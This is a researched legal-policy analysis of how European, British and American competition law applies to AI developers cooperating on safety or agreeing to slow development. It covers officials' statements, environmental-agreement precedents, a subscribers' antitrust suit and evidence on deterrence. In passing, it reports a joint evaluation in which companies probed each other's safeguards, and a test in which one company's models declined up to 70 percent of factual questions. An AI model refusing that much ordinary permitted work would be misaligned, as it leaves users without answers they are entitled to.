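Vestager oversaw the EU's digital policy as well as its competition policy, so it isn't always clear in which role she was speaking. At a meeting of EU and US officials in Sweden in May 2023, she called for a voluntary code of conduct that AI companies could sign while legislation was pending. Two weeks later, she told the BBC that AI's potential to discriminate was a more pressing concern than human extinction, which she thought unlikely.

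The G7 countries took up the idea of a code and published one that October. Its recommendations include that developers of advanced AI work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves. Vestager, the EU's chief competition enforcer, had championed an industry-wide code, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine rivals merely for exchanging the safety reports that this one recommends. But she was making digital policy at the time, and she could not have waived Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. The code also doesn't recommend that companies agree on a pace of development.

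In an April 2024 speech published by the European Commission, Vestager said that large platforms were "challenging democracy" and that general-purpose AI was "challenging humanity". For both, she pointed to the European model of governing technology, built on the idea of "tech to serve humans". She plainly took some of the dangers seriously, but her answer was legislation, and the speech gives little support to developers seeking permission to cooperate.

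The Commission's competition staff published a policy brief on generative AI and virtual worlds in September 2024. They discussed the scarcity of data, chips and skilled people, the risk that large companies would tie AI to their existing products, and deals in which a company hires most of a start-up's team instead of buying the start-up. Their remarks were about AI competition in general. Such briefs give the views of the staff who write them and do not bind the Commission. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, described British, American and European authorities in spring 2024 as determined not to "repeat the mistakes of the past", by which it meant letting one or two firms dominate (CER 2024).

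### September 2026: von der Leyen and Ribera

Four days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used her State of the Union address on 16 September to announce a meeting with AI developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). The meeting would cover how public authorities could help developers "pace the frontier", a phrase she took from Amodei.

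Von der Leyen is not a competition official, but she is closer to being one than a White House adviser is. She has a vote on the Commission's antitrust decisions because its members adopt them jointly. In 2026 the Commission also chose her former adviser on competition and digital policy, Anthony Whelan, to run its competition department.

Her offer was only an invitation to talk. Public authorities can help developers slow down by ordering them to, testing their models or chairing their meetings, but only an order would take their agreement outside Article 101. The EU's courts excuse companies when the law leaves them no choice, but not when officials merely encourage them. The next day, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned in its headline whether the EU can curtail AI. Most frontier developers are American, and the EU can more easily control what they sell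 in Europe than what they build in the United States.

Ribera spoke the day after von der Leyen, at Fordham University in New York. According to the European Commission's *Newsroom*, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open" but said it had sometimes come too late in digital markets, so Europe also needed rules in advance. Slater had argued nearly the reverse at Fordham a year earlier. Ribera said a key aim of her enforcement was to stop big technology companies from carrying their old dominance into AI. In June 2026, for example, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants (EUbusiness, *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU*, 2026).

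The remark relevant to a slowdown appears in a Law360 report, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The report almost certainly refers to the same speech, since it concerns Europe's top antitrust enforcer speaking on a Thursday, as Ribera did. If the headline is a fair summary, she said that competition reduces risk, which directly contradicts the developers' claim that it forces them to take risks.

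Both claims can be true, because they may be about different risks. Competition protects customers by letting them leave a company that mistreats them, and it limits the damage from a single faulty model because not everyone depends on that model. Ribera probably had risks of this kind in mind. In December 2025 she had linked competition enforcement to democratic governance and economic security, according to the economics consultancy CRA (2025).

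Competition does much less to protect people who aren't customers. An attacker will choose the least well-guarded model, so having more developers raises the chance that one of them is careless. A slowdown agreement is meant to address such dangers, so Ribera, as far as Law360 reports her argument, doesn't answer the developers' main point. Her argument is still a reason to keep any agreement narrow, because a broad one would weaken the protection that competition gives customers.

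Ribera also favoured regulation, or at least worried about the need for it, so she wasn't proposing to leave safety to the market. In a speech in Berlin in March 2026, excerpted by the European Commission, she had said that enforcers can support political goals, but that parliaments should set those goals and choose between them when they conflict. Stevens told the engineers much the same in 1978. On that view, legislators should decide whether to accept slower progress in exchange for more safety, not the companies or a competition commissioner. Ribera was talking about competition policy in general, not about Amodei's request.

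Law360 also reports that "a top U.S. official" said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were problematic. The remark came two days after Ferguson spoke of alarm bells and is noticeably milder. It is also one of the few official remarks from any country that specifically address safety cooperation. It suggests that at least one senior American official was still undecided, but a lawyer would need the speaker's name and agency before relying on it.

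*Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reported on 18 September that the French developer Mistral and others had accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. These companies have their own interests, and their accusation is not evidence of what the Commission thinks. It matters because a competitor can file a formal complaint with the Commission, which must then either pursue it or explain why not. Mistral's objection is also a little odd, since it would have a chance to catch up if only the leaders slowed down. Mistral presumably expected the slowdown to come with rules that would bind it too, or to last just long enough to protect the leaders.

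Ribera's officials may have thought less about agreements than about dominance because their cases are about dominance. Bologa (2026) wrote in *AI Antitrust* on 1 December that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating the monopolisation of key parts of the AI industry.

### Whom to ask for a waiver in Europe

When Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, Constantin said that "Europe has nobody to ask". If she meant that no European official can grant a waiver, that is nearly true of the EU, but at least one British official can.

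Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. Since then they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions in Article 101(3). The Commission can still exempt a whole class of agreements by regulation, which takes years, or send an informal letter like the one it sent the car industry in 2025. It can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. When the Commission reviewed the regulation containing that power in 2024, it had never used it.

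Under Britain's Competition Act 1998, the Secretary of State can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition, the British version of Article 101, for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers did this during the pandemic shortages of 2020 so that supermarkets could share information on stocks and coordinate limits on what each customer could buy, though not discuss prices. A British minister could do the same for AI developers without an act of Parliament, a power no American official has.

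The precedent would be of limited help to AI developers who agreed to slow down, because they would be asking to coordinate in order to supply less. The supermarkets were cooperating to keep food on the shelves, and the Commission's best-known pandemic letter let makers of generic medicines coordinate to produce more of the drugs that hospitals were running out of.

### Cooperation for the environment

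The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have both accepted that rivals may sometimes have to act together to do less harm. The Commission devoted a chapter of its 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (agreements between competitors) to "sustainability agreements". The CMA published guidance on environmental agreements in October 2023.

The Commission recognises a "first mover disadvantage". A company that switches to a cleaner but more expensive process may lose customers to rivals that don't, so none switches. In the right circumstances, an agreement between the companies can solve the problem. American courts have refused to hear this kind of argument since the engineers' case. AI developers make the same argument about safety, but their concern is being slower than rivals rather than having higher costs.

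The Commission treats agreements on common sustainability standards fairly leniently. It considers one unlikely to restrict competition if it meets six conditions:

- Any competitor can take part in writing the standard, by an open procedure.
- Companies that don't want to adopt it remain free not to.
- Those that do can go further than it requires.
- The participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.
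- Everyone has access to the result on fair terms.
- Either the standard doesn't significantly raise prices or lower quality, or the participants together have no more than 20 percent of the market.

The CMA's guidance is narrower in subject but offers more reassurance. Under the CMA's open-door policy, companies can discuss a planned agreement with it. If they do so in good faith and the CMA raises no concerns, it will not fine them, even if it later changes its mind. The Fairtrade Foundation used the policy within weeks, for a plan to have supermarkets make long-term commitments to buy Fairtrade goods. The CMA replied that it did not expect to take action.

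Two older Commission decisions show the limits more clearly than the guidance does. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement in which the makers of most of Europe's washing machines promised to stop producing the least efficient models. The agreement restricted output across nearly a whole industry, and the Commission allowed it partly because it would benefit the environment. It estimated that the gain to society would be more than seven times what buyers would pay in higher prices. Buyers would also recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills.

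In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. The Commission treated this limit on technical development as a restriction by object, even though the companies had not fixed prices.

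An agreement not to release models that fail a safety test resembles the washing-machine case, because it removes the worst products and leaves companies free to compete on the rest. A limit on how fast models may improve is closer to the diesel case, in which carmakers held back a benefit to the public. AI developers would say that they are holding back a danger, which is a real difference, but they would have to prove that claim.

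### What would carry over to AI safety

The Commission's chapter does not mention AI safety, but its definition of sustainability includes social aims such as human rights as well as environmental ones, so a developer could argue that protecting the public from dangerous models qualifies. The CMA limited its guidance to environmental aims, so a developer in Britain could use it only by analogy.

Four frontier developers could agree on a common safety test that meets the conditions for common standards if they let others help write it and each remained free to be stricter. Because they have well over 20 percent of the market between them, they would also have to show that the test did not significantly raise prices or lower quality. They should be able to show this if they agreed only on a test.

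The Commission's chapter offers some support for a short pause. The last of its four conditions for exemption is that an agreement must not eliminate competition. The Commission accepts that companies can meet this condition even if they stop competing for a limited time, provided that this has no effect on competition afterwards. That could help a pause joined by all the leading companies, which would otherwise seem to fail the condition. The Commission's example is an agreement to limit production of an unsustainable version of a product for a short period while a better one is introduced. Developers who wanted to hold back a flawed model for two months while they repaired it could cite that passage. It would be of little use for a pause of a year or two, because the order of the leading AI companies can change in weeks.

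The condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit is harder to meet. In the EU, the customers harmed by an agreement must gain enough from it to make up for their loss. Benefits to the wider public count only to the extent that those customers share in them. The Commission gives the example of drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel but also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton don't live near the fields where farmers use less water and fewer chemicals, so that benefit probably doesn't count.

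Suppose that a six-month delay costs European customers €400 million, and that it lowers the chance of a €2 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The delay is then worth €2 billion on average. If the disaster would hurt everyone in Europe equally, the result depends on how many Europeans are customers:

| Customers as a share of the population | Their part of the benefit | Does it cover their €400 million loss? |
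|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100 million | No |
| 20% | €400 million | Only just |
| 50% | €1 billion | Yes |

So many people now use AI, directly or through another product, that the customers and the public overlap a good deal. This makes the developers' case stronger than the usual complaint that the benefits go to outsiders would suggest. Their case would be like that of the drivers, unless the danger fell on a particular group, such as the people who rely on one country's power grid, in which case it would be like that of the cotton buyers.

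The CMA has gone further for agreements that combat climate change, counting the benefit to all British consumers, whether or not they buy the product. By that method, the whole €2 billion would count.

The outcome would depend on the estimate of the danger. If the delay lowered the chance of disaster by one in ten thousand, the total benefit would be €200 million, and the agreement would fail under either method. The Commission expects companies to back the benefits they claim with evidence, but AI developers have no measure of how much a delay reduces risk that is comparable to the carbon savings companies can measure under a climate agreement. An independent evaluator's finding about one specific flaw might be enough evidence, but a general belief that slower is safer would not be.

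European legislation also makes safety agreements harder to justify. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wanted became law in Europe in August 2025, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. Developers of the most capable models must now assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agreement between companies is not indispensable to a goal that the law already requires each of them to reach, unless they can show, for instance, that acting together is cheaper. As its rules on AI become stricter, the EU will be less willing to accept that companies need to agree on safety among themselves.

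The CMA said it treated climate change as a special case because of the size of the threat, its urgency and the binding targets the UK had already accepted. AI developers could cite the size and urgency of the threat from AI but not binding targets, because neither Parliament nor any treaty has set how much risk from AI is acceptable or how fast the technology should advance. The CMA did not extend the same treatment to agreements that protect wildlife, which also have wide public support, so it would probably want a clear political decision before extending it to AI.

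## Whether the remarks change what AI companies do

US and European officials have said very little about safety cooperation itself. Their silence does harm only if it stops companies from doing something useful that the law would allow. AI companies and their sympathisers say it has this effect. There is less evidence for this claim than one would expect from how often people repeat it, and some of the companies' own conduct is evidence against it.

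### How uncertainty could deter lawful work

Felstead has made the fullest case that competition law deters AI companies from cooperating on safety, and his argument doesn't depend on the law being strict. Much of the benefit of a joint safety project goes to the public, but the company bears the whole cost of an investigation or lawsuit, which can be large even if it wins. He adds that the mere possibility of a case may deter a company, even if its fear is not well founded. Deterrence would matter more in AI than in most industries, he thinks, because competition already pushes developers to neglect safety. He quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

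The logic is sound, but the same outcome can have another cause. Suppose two companies are each considering whether to let a rival test an unreleased model. Both value the test at $10 million and think there is a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500 million. They differ only in how much they expect to lose if the rival learns their secrets.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
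| Value of the joint test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss from leaked secrets | $4 million | $12 million |
| Expected legal cost (2% of $500 million) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Does it go ahead? | No | No |
| Does it go ahead if the legal risk halves? | Yes | No |

Clearer law would change A's decision but not B's, since B would refuse even with no legal risk. The two companies look the same to an outsider, because both refuse to cooperate and both can truthfully say that their lawyers are worried.

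The argument also applies only to work that is probably lawful. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause "the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns". If fear of the Sherman Act stops four developers from agreeing to delay their models, the law is working roughly as Congress and the courts intended, whether or not that is wise. The complaint about uncertainty is much stronger for exchanges of test results and accident reports.

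### What the companies say

Anthropic has asked for clearer antitrust rules more than once. Felstead quotes its statement that such rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar requests. It also reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

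These statements are probably sincere, but they come from interested parties. A company loses nothing by asking for more legal freedom, and blaming its lawyers looks better than admitting it doesn't want to help a competitor. The people who relayed the off-the-record remarks also advised the sponsors of the exemption bill, though they acknowledge that "competitive pressures and personal rivalries" may limit cooperation too.

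The most specific account is Chris Meserole's testimony to Congress in June 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. Commercial reluctance is a poor explanation, because all the companies lose money when someone copies their models and would gain by stopping it together. The testimony is an assertion by the head of the companies' own organisation, which wanted guidance, but it is better evidence than a general appeal for clarity because he identified a specific discussion the companies had avoided.

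Neither Felstead nor Just Security identifies a company that dropped a project after an official's speech. Just Security says that the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in December 2024 made the uncertainty worse, which is plausible. If so, companies should have cooperated less often afterwards, or at least more cautiously.

### What the companies have done

Some of the best-known cooperation followed the withdrawal of the guidelines. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information, though Felstead notes that very little is public about how the agreement works. That summer, about half a year after the withdrawal, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. By then Gail Slater had publicly rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies on grounds of national security.

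In the joint evaluation, each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested, among other things, whether the models flattered users or would help with misuse. OpenAI's tests included attempts to get past the models' safeguards and questions meant to elicit made-up facts. To allow proper testing, each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models, giving the other's researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Both published their results in August 2025. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.

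Companies' observed conduct disproves the strongest version of the deterrence claim. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Just Security, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees of rival developers. A year later, researchers at two fierce rivals were testing each other's models with neither guidance nor a safe harbour in place.

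Felstead replies that the companies kept to released models, "potentially due to the fear" that unreleased ones would attract regulators. Felstead offers this only as a possibility, and distrust between the companies would be enough to explain why neither handed over its next model. In the same month that the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models because it believed OpenAI was breaking terms against using them to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety evaluations.

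Anthropic has asked for clarity more persistently than any other company, but it still went ahead with its early-access scheme, Project Glasswing. ProMarket counts 40 participants and warns that enforcers could see the coalition as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se. Anthropic evidently considered that risk acceptable. The three companies that shared information about Chinese copying in April 2026 must have made a similar judgement.

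Sam Altman replied to Amodei's request for a waiver by saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to the Associated Press. The step he had committed OpenAI to was admitting outside evaluators, which a company can do alone, so his reply doesn't show that OpenAI felt free to coordinate its pace with rivals. His policy chief's confirmation that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is more useful evidence because it describes conduct, although the public has only the company's word for what the work involved.

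| Evidence | Observed or asserted? | Does it support deterrence? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' requests for clarity | Asserted by companies that would benefit | Somewhat |
| Meserole's testimony on distillation | Asserted, but about a specific omission | Yes |
| Off-the-record remarks about cautious lawyers | Asserted anonymously and second-hand | Somewhat |
| The 2025 joint evaluation | Observed, with published results | No, except perhaps for unreleased models |
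| Project Glasswing | Observed | No |
| The April 2026 information sharing | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources | No, though it stopped short of countermeasures |
| Altman's refusal to wait | Asserted by a company | No, but it may concern only work done alone |

Taken together, this suggests that legal uncertainty limits how far cooperation goes more than it prevents cooperation altogether.

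### Miller's existing routes

Miller, the lawyer who thinks the debate over a waiver understates the companies' freedom, says several existing avenues offer "different degrees of protection and oversight". This is a claim about the law, not about what companies do, so it doesn't refute Felstead, because lawyers can be too cautious about legal conduct. But if Miller is right, companies that want to cooperate have less excuse for waiting.

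American law has routes of this kind, including business review letters and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can also authorise safety coordination without a new federal law. State authorisation would protect companies from both the agencies and private federal antitrust suits, but only under the conditions that the FTC doubted the truck makers had met.

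Just Security objects that these routes suit slow, formal projects. A review letter can take months, and the research statute generally requires a written agreement, but an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw may want to phone a counterpart that afternoon. The objection is fair for emergencies but much less convincing for joint testing that companies could plan a year ahead. The research statute also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not help with a pause.

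### The subscribers' lawsuit

Companies have some reason to fear antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing models, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

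The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on what executives said in public. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour, Altman followed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path forward. The plaintiffs also point to an earlier statement, from July, in which senior staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and to a working group that they say had met regularly since then. According to Stan, they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

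The plaintiffs also do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Enforcers such as Meador and Ferguson have worried that safety could be a pretext, but after the engineers' case, a private plaintiff can accept that everyone was sincere and still argue that the agreement is illegal. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption, only to rivals acting together before they have one.

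The first weakness in the case is the difficulty of proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and the firm promise Altman made was about evaluators. Amodei had written that some of the coordination would need government support, which makes his essay look more like a proposal than a completed deal. The working group could provide the missing evidence if it discussed release dates or the pace of training, but discussion of test methods would help the defence.

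The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they have lost anything. They say they paid the usual price for a product that improved more slowly than it would have under competition, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers, those subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would come to $360 million. But the plaintiffs concede that the agreement had not yet affected the products. They argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives. That may be enough to ask for an injunction, but it is a weak basis for damages.

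By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due in mid-October. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. It had not certified a class by early October, and it does not appear to have ruled on the merits since.

The subscribers' case is weak, but it shows that an official's reassurance has limits. If Omeed Assefi had told the companies in April that he welcomed talks about pacing, the subscribers could still have sued, because private plaintiffs don't need an enforcer's permission. The plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to coordinate. A friendly interview would not have changed those facts. The President's encouragement of "self-policing" in late September did not end the case either.

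The case could make companies more reluctant to ask for legal clarity. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent. The first inference is weak, because careful companies also ask about conduct they believe is lawful. Still, lawyers who read the complaint will prefer that their clients approach the Antitrust Division privately rather than in an essay.

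The lawsuit supports Felstead's view that the danger is real, but only for cooperation on slowing down, which is what the subscribers alleged. Nobody appears to have sued over the 2025 joint evaluation, although the companies publicised it themselves.

### The Chamber of Commerce survey

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat it as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection when competing AI companies agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". The Chamber suggested two possible answers. The first was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from illegal restraints. The second was that companies need "an exemption or guidance", because such agreements are plainly risky whatever the motive.

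Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Some wanted neither. One preferred advance regulation of AI, arguing that the developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public. Another admitted that the lack of an exemption could deter useful cooperation, but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested a standards body instead. One respondent, by contrast, thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

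Several of those who favoured guidance recommended business review letters. One urged agencies to reply promptly and said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That respondent also objected to the Chamber's first option because it seemed to invite agencies to weigh safety against competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids.

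The Chamber is a business lobby, and it chose the panel. It published the answers without names and gave no count, so "most" could mean a narrow majority or nearly everyone. The second option combined an exemption with guidance, which left no natural choice for experts who wanted guidance but no exemption, even though that turned out to be the most common view. The question was also about slowing releases, but some answers were about safety cooperation in general. An expert who said that existing law can handle "legitimate cooperation" may well think that a slowdown agreement isn't legitimate.

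The survey is therefore useful mainly for the reasons the experts gave. It gives little support to the idea that companies need an exemption, and it has no evidence on whether they avoid cooperating without one. Companies may not be able to get an exemption anyway. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. But the experts' preferred remedy would leave companies open to lawsuits like the subscribers'.

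### Telling fear from reluctance

Better evidence would come from cases where the legal risk and the commercial motive point in different directions. A company that publishes an accident report on its own website makes no agreement with anyone, so Section 1 gives it almost no reason to hesitate. If it shares such reports with neither the public nor its rivals, the obstacle is probably embarrassment or secrecy. (This test works only for flaws that are safe to describe, since nobody should publish a recipe for getting past a model's safeguards.)

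Six large developers and technology companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI does not, according to Just Security. All seven are subject to the Sherman Act and have heard the same speeches, so the law alone can't explain why SpaceXAI hasn't joined.

Changes in the law can also help show whether legal risk deters companies from cooperating, because they alter that risk while leaving rivalry much as it was. The antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance later said he had seen little change in how companies share. This is evidence against the idea that legal risk strongly deters them, though many companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, and the agencies' 2014 statement remained in force. If the agencies publish new collaboration guidelines with an example about red-teaming,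 researchers could see whether companies begin joint tests of unreleased models. If none did within a year or two, the claim that lawyers had been the main obstacle would look doubtful.

Companies could settle much of the question themselves. They could ask the Antitrust Division for a letter on a specific programme of joint testing, which would show that they want the programme enough to pursue it. They could also let an independent researcher see which joint projects their staff had proposed, who had rejected them and why. Legal advice is usually confidential, but an engineer's proposal or a manager's worry about losing a lead often isn't. If the subscribers' case reaches the stage where the plaintiffs can demand documents, some of that material may become public even if the companies object.
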